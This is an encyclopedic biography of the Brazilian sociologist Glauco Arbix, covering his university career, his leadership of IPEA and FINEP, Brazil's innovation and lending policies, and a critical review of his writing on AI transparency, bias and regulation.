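# Glauco Arbix: sociologist, innovation policymaker and commentator on artificial intelligence

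## Training, university career and public posts

Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix is a Brazilian sociologist who has spent most of his career on how industry adopts new technology and how governments can help it do so. He is a professor at the University of São Paulo (USP), a large state-funded public university. From 2003 to 2006 he led the Institute of Applied Economic Research (IPEA), the federal government's economic and social research institute. From 2011 to 2015 he headed FINEP, the federal agency that finances science, technology and innovation through loans and grants. In those years the president appointed the heads of both. More recently he has written and spoken about artificial intelligence, partly from a post at USP's Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI), which opened in 2020 with money from IBM and FAPESP, São Paulo state's public research funding agency.

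Arbix came to AI through his work on industry. At USP in December 2025, he introduced the engineer and economist Carlos Américo Pacheco as leader of the university's new Responsible AI Chair. He said that the chair's members could not design new algorithms but could find people who can, and that they wanted to work on regulation, the labour market and the safety of AI systems (Arbix, 2025, *De olho no futuro*). He argued that AI is the first technology to cut the cost of cognition drastically, and that it therefore enters work that people had until recently thought only they could do. *Uma IA responsável não emergirá de forma automática* (Pacheco, Freire and Arbix, 2025), an article of the same date, treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that spreads through most of the economy and makes further inventions possible, as electricity did. The term is common in innovation studies,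 the field in which Arbix had worked for two decades.

Most of the published facts about Arbix's career come from Arbix himself. The research funder FAPESP's profile, *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, cites Lattes as its source, the national database in which Brazilian researchers fill in their own CVs. BrCris, a federal portal of research information, has an entry of the same title with much of the same wording. When several such pages agree on a date, the date probably comes from one statement copied several times. People who had no part in writing his CV provide better evidence for his two big federal jobs.

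His public posts were these:

| Years | Post | President of Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–2006 | President of IPEA | Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva |
| 2003–2006 | General coordinator of the presidency's strategic affairs unit (NAE) | Lula |
| 2006–2009 | Member of an advisory group to the UN Development Programme | (a UN post) |
| 2007–2010 or 2011 | Member of the National Science and Technology Council | Lula, and Dilma Rousseff if the term ran into 2011 |
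| 2011–2015 | President of FINEP | Rousseff |

### Doctorate and university career

His doctoral thesis at USP, *Uma aposta no futuro* ("A bet on the future") (Arbix, 1995), examined the first three years of the car industry's "sectoral chamber", a forum in which government, manufacturers and unions negotiated, and the emergence of what the subtitle calls meso-corporatism. Corporatism here means that the state bargains over policy with organisations of employers and workers. "Meso" means that this bargaining takes place at the level of a single industry, between the firm and the national economy. The five examiners included the economist Paul Singer and the sociologist Francisco de Oliveira.

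Arbix also discussed the chamber in a journal article, *A câmara proscrita ou o desperdício institucional do governo FHC* ("The proscribed chamber, or the institutional waste of the government of President Fernando Henrique Cardoso"). He wrote that confrontation had marked the whole of the 1980s, and that in 1991 the three parties found a new way to handle their tensions, by negotiating while they continued to disagree. He named this "conflictive cooperation" and thought the change could only be partial and temporary. Political resistance to three-way bargaining revived under the government's protection, until the chamber had almost lost its place as a permanent forum. By his account, the chamber had by then given a decisive push to the industry's recovery, a strong claim from an obvious sympathiser. A book chapter followed, *A câmara banida* ("The banished chamber"; Arbix, 1997).

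Around the time of the doctorate he taught at the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a private school of business and public administration in São Paulo (1995), and then in the political science department at UNICAMP, the state university in Campinas (1996–1997). His department's page at the University of São Paulo, *Glauco Antonio Truzzi Arbix*, gives these dates and also lists postdoctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1999 and at the London School of Economics in 2002. The research areas listed on the page are economic and industrial sociology, and the themes include technology, innovation theory and industrialisation.

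He later earned the livre-docência, a qualification that Brazilian universities award after the doctorate for a further thesis and examinations. At USP it opens the way to the senior professorial ranks. His thesis was titled "Inovar ou Inovar: A Indústria Brasileira entre o Passado e o Futuro" ("Innovate or innovate: Brazilian industry between the past and the future"). The journalist Carlos Juliano Barros opened an interview with Arbix by quoting the title, which he thought summed up Arbix's whole mission at FINEP (Barros, 2011, *Presidente da Finep quer tornar a agência um banco de fomento*). Since his first thesis, Arbix's attention had moved from how the parties in an industry share out its future to whether Brazilian industry would have a future without new products and processes.

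Arbix was a full professor ("professor titular", the top rank) by 2015, since the author note to Arbix and Miranda (2015), in *Inovação em tempos difíceis*, gives him that title. The exact date of his promotion is unclear.

### IPEA and the strategic affairs unit, 2003–2006

Lula took office in January 2003, and Arbix went to IPEA that year. The institute was then almost forty years old, and for its anniversary the historians D'Araujo, Farias and Hippolito collected 35 testimonies in *IPEA* from people who had shaped it. In the first, João Paulo dos Reis Velloso recounts its founding. In 1964 the planning minister, Roberto Campos, asked him to set up a body outside routine administration that would do applied economic research and help the government plan over the medium and long term. It became a public foundation in 1967. Throughout its first four decades it answered to whichever ministry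 or secretariat handled planning, except for a period in the early 1990s under the finance ministry. IPEA's studies inform both government decisions and public debate about them.

The same book is good evidence that Arbix was president of IPEA. It lists him at the head of the board, above six directors, and its last chapter, "The president", is an interview with him. An article in the newspaper Estadão (2023) about the economist Marcio Pochmann's time in charge of IPEA also names Arbix as president in Lula's first government, before Pochmann arrived.

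In the same years that he ran a research institute under the planning ministry, Arbix also coordinated the NAE (Núcleo de Assuntos Estratégicos), a unit of the presidency that FAPESP describes as an advisory board to the president. English versions of his CV call it either the "Strategic Unit" or the "Center for Strategic Affairs", but both names refer to the same post. He told Barros that he was also one of the coordinators of the industrial policy that the government launched in 2004.

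He joined the UN Development Programme's Group of Advisers in 2006, as his IPEA presidency ended, and served until 2009. This role appears only on pages that draw on his own CV.

### The Innovation Observatory and the years abroad

In 2007, back at USP, Arbix and Mario Sergio Salerno started the Observatory for Innovation and Competitiveness, which is based at the university's Institute of Advanced Studies (IEA). Salerno, a professor of production engineering, had been IPEA's director of sectoral studies under Arbix. Celso dos Santos Fonseca, IPEA's director of administration and finance in those years, later became the Observatory's executive secretary.

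The group also had formal ties to Brasília. Arbix's slides presenting it on 1 October 2007, IEA-USP's *Observatório da Inovação e Competitividade* (2007), list its partners as IPEA, ABDI (the federal industrial development agency) and CGEE (a centre for strategic studies in science and technology). Its stated mission was to increase understanding of innovation in the Brazilian economy and to supply material for improving both innovation and the economy's competitive performance. The case for the project rested on research IPEA had published since 2004, which counted 1,199 industrial firms, 1.7% of the total, as innovators. These firms took 25.9% of industry's revenue and paid a wage premium of 23%. The argument was that a country with so few such firms needed to know what stopped the others from innovating.

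By then, the group was working with ABDI to compare how seven countries (the United States, Canada, France, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Finland and Japan) mobilised government and business for innovation, and it published the results as a book in 2008. It was also working with IPEA to commission twenty studies from researchers who would use linked official data on firms, workers and trade. Plans for 2008 included a database of Brazil's laws and rules on innovation and an online self-assessment tool for companies.

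Arbix was general coordinator until 2011, when he left for FINEP. A later set of slides with the same title, IEA-USP's *Observatório da Inovação e Competitividade*, lists him as coordinator "temporarily on leave" and Salerno as in charge. By then, people from economics, social medicine and law had joined the group, which was planning a national system of indicators for engineering. Engineering's share of Brazilian graduates had fallen from 5.6% in 2000 to 5.1% in 2008. The membership list in Borsanelli's *Innovation and Competitiveness Observatory* (2013), published for the IEA and updated in 2014, names Salerno as general coordinator and Arbix as one of several coordinators. More recent versions of Arbix's CV list him as head of the Observatory again, so he seems to have returned to the post after FINEP.

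Between his two federal jobs, Arbix had postdoctoral stays at the University of California, Berkeley (2008), Columbia University (2009) and MIT (2010), according to *Center for Artificial Intelligence*, the leadership page of the AI centre C4AI. Brazilian academics use "postdoctoral" for research leave at any stage of a career, and Arbix had already run a national institute by then. His department's page also lists a stay at Columbia in 2007 and a Fulbright New Century Scholarship in 2009–2010.

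Arbix was also twice a Tinker Visiting Professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, in 2010 and in autumn 2022, funded by a US foundation that works on Latin America. The Tinker Foundation's *Tinker Visiting Professor* lists him in Wisconsin's sociology department for the fall term of the 2022–2023 academic year and notes that he had held a Tinker professorship there before. His department's page gives the date as 2010, and the Portuguese text on BrCris gives "2010, 2022". The FAPESP profile has "2010-2022", which would make it a twelve-year appointment, but the hyphen is a mistake for a comma. He could hardly have stayed throughout, since he spent four of those years running FINEP from Rio de Janeiro.

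The Tinker Foundation dates Arbix's time at Berkeley to 2007, while the Portuguese CV and the C4AI page both list 2008. The later date is more likely, though a stay across the 2007–2008 academic year would explain the difference.

Arbix joined the National Science and Technology Council, which advises the president on science policy, in 2007, but the evidence does not settle whether he left in 2010 or 2011. The University of São Paulo gives 2011, while FAPESP and the Tinker Foundation give 2010. BrCris gives 2010 in its English text and 2011 in its Portuguese text, so the inconsistency probably started in Arbix's own CV. An author note on the commentary site Project Syndicate, *Glauco Arbix*, lists him as a council member alongside an article of November 2010, which is consistent with either year. The difference matters little except for whether he served under Rousseff, who took office in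 January 2011.

### FINEP and the return to USP

Rousseff's government put Arbix in charge of FINEP in 2011. The interview with Barros, held at the agency's headquarters, describes what he had taken over. (The web page is dated July 2011, but Arbix says the industrial policy he worked on in 2003 and 2004 is eight years old, so the interview probably took place in 2012.) FINEP was investing five to six billion reais a year. It borrowed and lent like a bank, but it also financed universities and research institutes and gave companies grants to reduce the risk of developing a technology. Since 1971 it had administered the national fund for scientific and technological development, which draws on levies paid by industries such as oil and electricity. Arbix wanted to turn the agency into a proper development bank for innovation.

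He left in 2015 and returned to research at the Observatory. The following year he published *2002-2014* (Arbix, 2016), a critical history of the innovation policies he had helped to run. He later turned to AI. C4AI's undated leadership page lists him as impact coordinator, on leave, with a colleague acting in his place, while his CV lists him as head of the centre's humanities area.

In 2026 he was still at USP. That year the university's newspaper, Jornal da USP, published his article on a watermark from the AI company Anthropic. His by-line in the index of the newspaper's *Arquivos anuais* (2026) is "professor", with no rank, at the Faculty of Philosophy, Languages and Human Sciences, which includes the sociology department. His department's page lists him as full professor. The same index lists a chemist as professor emeritus, so the plain title weakly suggests that Arbix had not retired.

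## Innovation policy at IPEA and FINEP and in his research

Arbix titled his livre-docência thesis "Innovate or innovate", and in much of his later work on industry he explains why he thinks Brazil has no alternative to innovating. He gave his reasoning at length in an article written with the sociologist Zil Miranda in 2015, the year he left FINEP.

An economy can grow because more people work or because each worker produces more. Arbix and Miranda argued that Brazil had relied mostly on adding workers, and that output per worker had barely moved since the late 1970s, under governments with very different economic policies. Such growth comes in spurts because it needs either a reserve of people to bring into work or favorable conditions abroad, such as the Chinese demand for commodities that lifted Brazil's economy until 2010, and it fades when these run out.

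Arbix and Miranda's emphasis on innovation is easier to dispute. They accepted the usual explanations for low productivity (poor infrastructure, a lopsided tax system, weak competition, little investment) and conceded that serious research has not settled what restarts growth. They still considered innovation the most important factor, and defined it as a continuous ability to absorb, adapt and produce new technology. Arbix had told Barros that innovation belongs in companies, where people have the means to turn an idea into a product. Since companies will not take on all the risk of new technology themselves, he wanted the state to share it. In the 2015 article, he and Miranda added that a recession is the worst time to stop supporting innovation. Their favourite example was Finland, where output fell by 10% over four years in the early 1990s. The Finnish government raised taxes and cut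 other spending, but put more money into research and education.

There is good evidence that Brazilian productivity stagnated from 1980 to about 2002. IPEA's *Inovação e competitividade* (2005), a chapter of a report on the state of the nation from Arbix's term, measures productivity as GDP per worker. It doubled between 1960 and 1980, and in 2002 it was roughly back at its 1980 level. The average Brazilian worker produced 35% as much as the average American in 1980 and 24% in 2002. A newspaper essay by Arbix and Freire (2019), *Sem inovação, Brasil se condena ao zigue-zague, dizem sociólogos* ("Without innovation, Brazil condemns itself to zigzag, sociologists say"), gave a growth rate of 1.3% a year since 1990, against 3% in Chile and 8.8% in China. By that figure Brazil grew slowly after 1990 rather than stagnating, though some of the growth only made up for losses in the 1980s.

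The reason to blame companies rather than universities is that scientific knowledge was growing and industry made little use of it. Brazilians' share of the world's scientific articles rose from 0.44% in 1981 to 1.55% in 2002, according to IPEA, yet in 2002 they received 96 of more than 167,000 US patents. Farming is an exception. Agricultural productivity grew by 3.3% a year from 1975 to 2002, which IPEA credited to research, particularly at Embrapa, a state-owned research company. This supports Arbix's view of what technology can do, but only partly supports his thesis, because much of the inventing was done in a public laboratory.

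### IPEA's studies of firms

During Arbix's presidency, IPEA's researchers combined for the first time official surveys of industry and of innovation, trade data, employment records and the central bank's data on foreign capital. The combined data covered about 72,000 industrial firms with at least ten employees, which accounted for some 90% of industrial output. João Alberto De Negri and Mario Sergio Salerno edited the resulting book, and Arbix wrote a chapter with them on Brazilian firms that had expanded abroad. These firms employed more people and paid them better, and the three authors thought innovation helped firms expand abroad and grow at home.

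The researchers sorted firms into three groups by how they competed. Firms in the leading group had launched a product new to the Brazilian market between 1998 and 2000 and exported at prices at least 30% above those of other Brazilian exporters. The second group, makers of standard goods, consisted of the remaining exporters, plus non-exporters that matched them in productivity. All other firms were classed as lagging behind. The averages below are IPEA's figures for 2000.

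| | Innovators with premium exports | Makers of standard goods | Lagging firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 1,199 | 15,311 | 55,486 |
| Share of all firms | 1.7% | 21.3% | 77.1% |
| Monthly pay | R$1,255 | R$749 | R$431 |
| Workers' schooling | 9.1 years | 7.6 years | 6.9 years |
| Research and development (R&D), share of revenue | 3.06% | 0.99% | 0.39% |
| Exports per firm | US$11.4 million | US$2.1 million | almost none |

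The 1.7% that Arbix's Observatory later quoted is therefore a very narrow count. On the broad definition, 31.5% of firms had introduced a new product or process. Of the European countries compared, only Greece had a lower rate. Most of these products and processes were new only to the firm itself. The economist Roberto Vermulm, who reviewed the book, reports that 2,975 firms launched a product new to the Brazilian market and that 1,199 of them also earned the export premium (Vermulm (2005), in *Inovações, Padrões Tecnológicos e Desempenho das Firmas Industriais Brasileiras*). Because the narrow definition includes export success, the last row of the table cannot show that innovation leads to exports. A separate estimate, that innovating makes a firm 16% more likely to export, is more direct evidence.

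The leading firms paid 67% more than makers of standard goods, but they were also much larger. After the researchers controlled for about 200 other variables, the difference was 11%. (The Observatory's slides gave 23%, perhaps from a comparison with a different group.) Vermulm thought the book essential reading for specialists, but warned that its conclusions about the direction of cause and effect were open to dispute. Firms that are already productive can afford research, so the research may not be what made them productive.

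The same figures could support a different policy. The lagging firms employed nearly two in five of the workers covered (multiplying the number of firms by their average staff), and their output per worker was less than a seventh of the leading group's. About three-quarters of these firms had introduced nothing new. Helping them to install machinery that already exists might raise national productivity more than helping a thousand firms to reach the technological frontier. Arbix's definition of innovation would cover this, since it includes absorbing other people's technology, but the programmes he later ran at FINEP tended to favour firms that already had technical staff.

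### The industrial policy of 2004 and the innovation laws

In March 2004 the government launched its Industrial, Technological and Foreign Trade Policy (PITCE), the first industrial policy of its kind in more than 25 years. The government made innovation the policy's central aim and chose a few promising fields, including biotechnology, biomass and nanotechnology.

Two laws followed. The Innovation Law of December 2004 let public research institutions share laboratories and staff with companies, and let researchers take unpaid leave to start a business. It also let the federal government buy minority stakes in companies, give them grants to develop new products, and commission technology that did not yet exist. The Lei do Bem ("Law of Good") of 2005 added tax breaks for industrial R&D and support for firms that hired researchers.

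The main evidence for Arbix's part in the policy is his own statement that he was one of its coordinators. The claim is plausible, given his two posts at the time and how closely the policy's diagnosis resembles that of IPEA's researchers. His part in the laws is harder to establish. IPEA's account of the Innovation Law describes a debate with universities and business, a bill from the executive and amendments in Congress, but names no individuals. Arbix, Salerno and colleagues later wrote in *Avanços, equívocos e instabilidade das políticas de inovação no Brasil* ("Advances, mistakes and instability of innovation policies in Brazil", 2017) that PITCE opened the way for both laws, which would give Arbix an indirect share of the credit.

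### FINEP's loans and grants, and the plan for a bank

FINEP's loans make capital cheaper for companies through below-market interest, longer grace periods and more flexible guarantees. Unlike loans, its grants reduce what a company loses if the technology fails, because the company does not repay them. Medium and large companies generally borrowed from FINEP directly, while small ones mostly borrowed FINEP funds through regional lenders.

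Arbix thought all this far too small. He told Barros that he imagined FINEP paying out R$40 billion to R$50 billion a year within ten years, about eight times its existing level. He described the obstacle as partly a matter of bookkeeping. Because the central bank did not supervise FINEP, the government recorded treasury money for the agency as a cost, like wages, whereas it counted money for BNDES, the large federal development bank, as an investment because it would be repaid. Official status as a financial institution would remove that disadvantage.

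He also complained about the national science fund (FNDCT), which FINEP administers. The fund then had R$1.7 billion, and a single research reactor for making medical isotopes would have cost R$600 million to R$700 million. A laboratory with an approved R$40 million project would receive about R$3 million a year.

FINEP did not become the bank he described, either during his term or soon after it. Rauen, Saavedra and Hamatsu's *Impactos do crédito direto da Finep no esforço de P&D* charts the innovation loans that FINEP and BNDES paid out from 2009 to 2016. The amounts peaked in 2014 and never exceeded R$9 billion a year, far below Arbix's target. In a presentation to Congress, Pansera (2025), then FINEP's president, still described it as a public company attached to the science ministry, though that description alone would not rule out a bank, since BNDES is also a public company.

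### Inova Empresa

The largest programme of his term was Inova Empresa ("Innovate, Company"), which the government announced in March 2013 for FINEP and BNDES to run. Twelve ministries took part. Public calls covered fields such as health, renewable energy, oil and gas, defence and agriculture. A company could apply for a loan, a grant and money for a university partner together. Previously, applicants had to seek each of these separately.

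The government announced R$32.9 billion for the programme. According to Arbix and colleagues, 2,715 companies and 223 research institutions asked for R$98.7 billion, and by the end of 2014 the agencies had signed contracts for more than R$30 billion. They took the last figure from FINEP's own management report. The contracts were to be paid in instalments as projects advanced, so companies had not received the full R$30 billion by then, and part of it was BNDES's money. The yearly loan payments in Rauen and colleagues' chart are far smaller, as expected for a programme planned to run over several years.

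Arbix and colleagues took the R$98.7 billion as evidence that Brazilian companies wanted to invest in risky technology, but it may also reflect demand for cheap credit. Andrade calculated in *Implicit subsidies in loans* that below-market interest was worth an average of R$8.6 million per loan to FINEP's borrowers. On fixed-rate loans, the average gain was 21.5% of the loan's present value. The subsidies peaked in 2013 and 2014, when Inova Empresa was at its height. These terms gave even companies with fairly cautious projects good reason to apply. The federal *Relatório de avaliação do FNDCT* (2022) also discusses whether the fund should go on charging FINEP itself a subsidised long-term rate.

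In Arbix's theory, grants matter most because they lead companies to attempt things they would otherwise avoid. Yet grants were among the instruments the finance ministry cut most, as Arbix and colleagues complained.

### His own verdict on the policies

Arbix comes closest to evaluating the policies he had worked on in their 2017 article. The advances it lists are mostly legal and institutional: the two innovation laws, grants for companies, and Embrapii, an agency the government set up in 2013 on the model of Germany's Fraunhofer institutes to fund industrial research. It also lists the rise in national R&D spending from 1.01% of GDP in 2003 to 1.24% in 2013.

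The first mistakes were in PITCE itself, which lacked clear instruments, money and governance. The group of senior ministers meant to steer it broke up soon after the launch. Its 2008 successor named so many priority sectors, 24 in all, that in practice it had no priorities, and it relied on subsidies and protection. The government set four targets for 2010, including business R&D of 0.65% of GDP, and missed them all. A huge investment-loan programme that grew out of this policy reserved at most 4% of its funds for innovation. Brasil Maior ("Greater Brazil"), which followed in 2011 under the finance ministry, cut payroll taxes. This favoured companies with many employees, which tended to be less innovative. Arbix and Miranda had already called this regressive in 2015.

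Arbix is judging his own work here. The article states his former posts and those Salerno held at IPEA and at the industrial development agency ABDI, which paid for the underlying study. It acknowledges that PITCE failed to take effect, but it criticizes most heavily the policy of 2008, when Arbix was out of government, and a plan that another ministry ran while he was at FINEP. It calls Inova Empresa a "success" based on applications and contracts, and gives no figures on what the projects produced.

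His tone also changed after he left office. In the interview with Barros, he played down budget cuts at the science ministry and said the situation for innovation had never been so positive. About five years later, he and his co-authors wrote that spending on science, technology and innovation had begun to fall in 2011, his first year at the agency. An agency head who is asking the government for money has obvious reasons not to say that its spending is falling.

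### Evaluations of the loans

Rauen and colleagues asked whether FINEP's direct loans led companies to do more research or merely replaced money they would have spent anyway. They matched each company that signed its first loan between 2005 and 2014 with a company that had no loan but was similar in size, age, industry, region, foreign ownership and share of graduates. Since yearly figures on R&D spending do not exist for Brazilian firms, they counted scientific and technical staff, whose number tends to rise and fall with that spending. From the year before the contract to the year after it, this staff grew by about 106% on average among borrowers and 29% among the others. The difference of 76 percentage points rules out the possibility that public money simply replaced private money.

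The estimate probably overstates the effect. A company that applies for an innovation loan usually has a project in mind, and some start work before the contract is signed. Matching companies on size and industry cannot correct for these existing plans. These growth rates also give great weight to companies that began with very few technical staff. Borrowers did not become more research-intensive, since technical staff remained the same share of their workforce, though that share fell by just under one percentage point among the companies without loans.

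*Plano Inova Empresa* (Hamatsu, 2022), a doctoral thesis at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, evaluated Inova Empresa by combining matching with a comparison of changes over time. It found that the programme backed riskier and more innovative projects than usual, encouraged research partnerships, and improved the technological effort and performance of the companies it supported. These are the most favourable results for Arbix's time at FINEP, but they are not fully independent. Newton Hamatsu works at FINEP and interviewed Arbix for the thesis. He was an adviser in FINEP's presidency when he co-wrote the study of direct loans, and his two co-authors on that study were at IPEA.

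National figures are less encouraging. Between 2000 and 2013 federal spending on R&D grew by 133% and business spending by 61%, according to Arbix and Miranda. Arbix had told Barros that each public dollar for innovation draws about one more from companies. The totals give this claim little support, though they do not refute it, because much federal money goes to universities. In innovation surveys, 17.6% of industrial firms introduced a new product in 1998–2000 and 25.2% a new process (IPEA). The figures for manufacturing in a 2014 survey, which Arbix and Freire quote, were 18.3% and 32.7%. After a decade of innovation policy, the share of firms introducing new products had barely risen. The share with new processes had grown more, but in the earlier survey 83% of such firms said that another company was mainly responsible for the process, which usually means that they had bought equipment.

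These figures can't be used to judge Arbix's performance as head of FINEP. He took over in 2011, after most of the years covered by the spending figures and the loan study. The treasury decided how much FINEP could lend, the finance ministry cut its grants, and a deep recession followed the 2014 peak. His own contribution is easier to see in the design of Inova Empresa, which combined loans with grants and issued calls for specific technologies. Hamatsu names him and João De Negri as key figures in creating it.

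## His scholarly writing on artificial intelligence

Five years after leaving FINEP, Arbix published *A transparência no centro da construção de uma IA ética* ("Transparency at the centre of building an ethical AI"), a long article in Novos Estudos, the journal of CEBRAP, a research centre in São Paulo. Arbix (2020) asked what a society should demand of systems whose decisions even their makers cannot fully explain. He wrote it more than two years before ChatGPT, so most of his examples are systems that classify and predict, such as those that score loan applicants or suggest a diagnosis.

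### AI as a general-purpose technology

Since researchers do not agree on a definition of AI, Arbix chose a modest one: an interactive system that can operate with some autonomy and learn by itself. He compared its importance to that of the steam engine, electricity and digital computing. He gave four reasons for calling it a general-purpose technology, citing work by the economist Iain Cockburn and colleagues:

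- AI has uses in practically every sector of the economy.
- It improves performance in the areas that adopt it and leads to more innovations there.
- It strengthens research and development.
- Scientists and inventors increasingly rely on it as a basic tool for new discoveries.

The points about research and discovery overlap, and they matter most to his case. A technology that speeds up the search for other technologies could raise growth for much longer than one that only makes existing work cheaper. That possibility would naturally interest Arbix, who had long argued that Brazil must innovate. But he offered little evidence that AI was already having this effect in 2020, so his list was partly a forecast.

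In 2020 and again in 2024, Arbix rejected technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. Comparisons of AI with steam and electricity can suggest this view. Arbix saw technologies as social artefacts, made by people with biases and habits who work under political and economic pressure. If these people's choices shape AI, society can hold them to account, but he also thought a handful of companies made most of the choices, which makes this difficult.

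### The black box and the price of accuracy

Arbix considered decision trees and Bayesian networks far easier to trace than neural networks. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain level, and anyone can follow the branches to the answer. A Bayesian network is a diagram of factors linked by stated probabilities. In a neural network, a training program adjusts the strengths of a huge number of connections until the outputs match the examples, but these strengths don't explain the network's answers. Arbix gave the example of a system that needs thousands of photographs to recognise a dog and ends up with a statistical pattern. People can see what goes into such a black box and what comes out, but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other.

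Arbix saw a dilemma in deep learning (neural networks with many layers), because the complexity that makes it so accurate also prevents users and creators from seeing how it reaches its results. He wanted explainability, which would let people trace a result back through the system, and auditability, which would let users or officials review, test and correct its decisions. He gave too little attention to the difference between the two. An inspector can test a system without understanding how it works, for instance by submitting two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

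Arbix left open whether accuracy could make up for the lack of transparency. In a footnote, he referred readers to a 2019 defence of black boxes in Science by the materials scientist Elizabeth Holm. Holm pointed out that people routinely accept human judgements without knowing where they come from. She thought it reasonable to use black boxes when a wrong answer does little harm compared with the value of a right one (as in targeted advertising), when they give the best results available, or when they prompt human research. For example, a system trained on images of the retina could tell men's eyes from women's, which no one had known was possible, and researchers then set out to learn why.

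Holm's argument answers much of Arbix's worry about AI in general, but it does little for the uses that troubled him most, because Holm assumed a user who can calculate the harm from errors and define the best result without ambiguity. In lending or criminal justice, errors usually harm someone other than the user. A bank that wrongly rejects a good customer gives up a little interest, but the customer may lose a house.

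The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that developers should build models that people can interpret from the start, since explaining a black box afterwards is likely to perpetuate bad practice. Where an interpretable model predicts about as well as a neural network, Arbix's dilemma disappears. Comparable accuracy seems plausible for a table of incomes and repayments, but much less so for photographs or language.

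For scientific uses, his emphasis on complexity also faces a philosophical objection. Sullivan (2022) argued that the main limit on understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models. The retina system fits this view, because examining its workings might show which pixels mattered, but researchers would still have to study eyes to find out why the sexes differ.

Arbix called the most complex algorithms impenetrable to human scrutiny, which was too strong even for neural networks. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the computations inside a network, have since traced some of them step by step. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they worked out how it completes a sentence such as "Ana and Pedro went to the shop, and Pedro gave a drink to". Some components detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining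 name into the answer. But Arbix's complaint largely held for the systems people used in 2026. Most detailed work of this kind covers small models or narrow tasks, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), and is still far from explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems. Those systems contain too many features for people to examine by hand, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes using AI models to interpret earlier ones as probably the only way forward.

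### The credit-scoring example

Some problems with AI systems arise before training. Arbix used the example of an app that approves or refuses credit. Its programmers must first decide what counts as creditworthy, which is hard to define. They may combine this with the lender's expected profit, the risk it will accept and the number of instalments that makes a loan worthwhile. Personal data such as age, income, sex and schooling can also influence the result.

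These choices can change who gets a loan, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two people each want to borrow R$1,000. The first would repay quickly, with R$60 in interest, and has a 2% chance of defaulting. The second would pay R$300 in interest over a longer period and has an 8% chance of defaulting. If a default costs the lender the full R$1,000, the expected profit is about R$39 on the first loan and R$196 on the second. Even if both made perfectly accurate predictions, a program that minimises defaults would choose the first applicant, and one that maximises profit would choose the second.

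Arbix also addressed the data used to train models. He quoted a warning by the computer scientist Solon Barocas and colleagues that models trained on an unrepresentative sample tend to make systematic errors, and that the usual checks miss these errors because they use data from the same sample. For example, a lender that has always refused people from a certain district has no record of how well they would repay. A model trained on its files may go on refusing them, and a test on those same files would not reveal the mistake. Even a sample of the whole population does not guarantee that a model works equally well for every group.

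Arbix concluded that programmers hold a great deal of power, often without anyone having planned it. The lending example supports this conclusion better than it supports his case against neural networks. A decision tree trained on the same files for the same purpose would have the same faults. It would be easier to inspect, but someone would still have to examine the company's decisions to learn why the lender had chosen profit over repayment.

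### Responsibility and enforcement

Some researchers had suggested that designers bear less responsibility as their systems become more autonomous. Arbix thought they bear more, because societies will not trust the technology otherwise. That explains why people would want such a rule, but not why it is fair to blame designers for behaviour they could not foresee. A better argument for the rule is that designers knew they could not predict the system's behaviour and released it anyway. Arbix came close to this argument when he noted how unpredictable autonomous systems are in ethical matters. He also argued that ethical rules should apply above all to the people and institutions around an algorithm, which spreads the responsibility beyond the individual programmer.

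Arbix had little faith in codes of ethics. By 2020 researchers had found broad agreement on five principles: transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies were setting up ethics boards, yet the problems kept growing. Most codes had no means of enforcement, and none of the principles came with a way to settle disagreements about its meaning. He also objected on democratic grounds, because lawmaking allows at least some public participation, whereas developers or corporate laboratories may settle the ethics of AI among themselves. He cited San Francisco, which had stopped its own agencies from using facial recognition after a series of errors.

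In his closing pages he asked for more precise laws and technical standards, and for professionals with proper training in the social effects of their work. Companies and universities should have expert committees with the authority to halt projects that break publicly announced ethical commitments. He suggested judging machine learning by its benefits and harms to human rights, and took the Toronto Declaration of 2018, a statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning, as a guide for public policy. For governments he listed four tasks:

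- create forums, national and state, where government, business, universities and civil society can design governance
- record and discuss good ethical practice
- develop the discussion of procedures for reducing ethical risks
- encourage ethical training for new AI researchers at every level of education

None of these four tasks involves enforcement, which he found missing from the codes. The committees would have real power but would belong to the institutions they were supposed to restrain. Arbix explained convincingly why voluntary ethics fails but left the design of the alternative mostly to others. His last sentence makes a more radical proposal than the four tasks, that if researchers cannot make today's AI more transparent, they should look for ways to move beyond its current forms, however advanced.

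### His 2020 view of human-like AI

Arbix distinguished narrow AI, which performs specific tasks, from strong AI, which would match human intelligence and, in his description, might also have consciousness and emotions. He named the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the inventor Raymond Kurzweil as taking seriously the idea that machines could improve their own code until they surpassed people and threatened human existence. He added in a footnote that Kurzweil, unlike Bostrom, expected machines to evolve in symbiosis with humans. Arbix called such research more than controversial but left the arguments for other work, saying only that humanity was very far from this kind of AI.

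His only stated reason for that judgement was his view that current systems did statistics rather than reasoning. By late 2026, AI systems were completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. His category of narrow AI no longer fits such systems. Their abilities do not settle whether a machine can be conscious, but the danger Bostrom described depends on what machines can do, whether or not they feel anything.

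### The 2024 dossier on AI in science

In 2024 the journal Revista USP published a set of articles on AI in research, covering fields from health and climate to farming and law. Jurandir Renovato, who wrote the issue's editorial, credits Arbix with conceiving and organising it. Arbix (2024) introduced the collection with *Potencial e riscos da IA na ciência* ("Potential and risks of AI in science"). He now called AI the most powerful technology humanity had created, and thought it too important for a few giant corporations to control almost completely.

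In 2020 he had described an oligopoly in the United States and China. He now added that companies had led the development of AI since 2016; before then, universities had done most of it. He argued that the companies' data and computers made them stronger than most countries, and that they used this strength to hold back regulation. He called self-regulation a "simulacro" (a pretence) that prolonged the hands-off policy governments had followed towards digital technology since the 1970s. He did not examine any company's safeguards, so his criticism rests on his earlier point about enforcement and on the record of online disinformation. He noted that developers were trying to bring smaller, open-source systems up to the level of the largest ones, but did not predict which would prevail.

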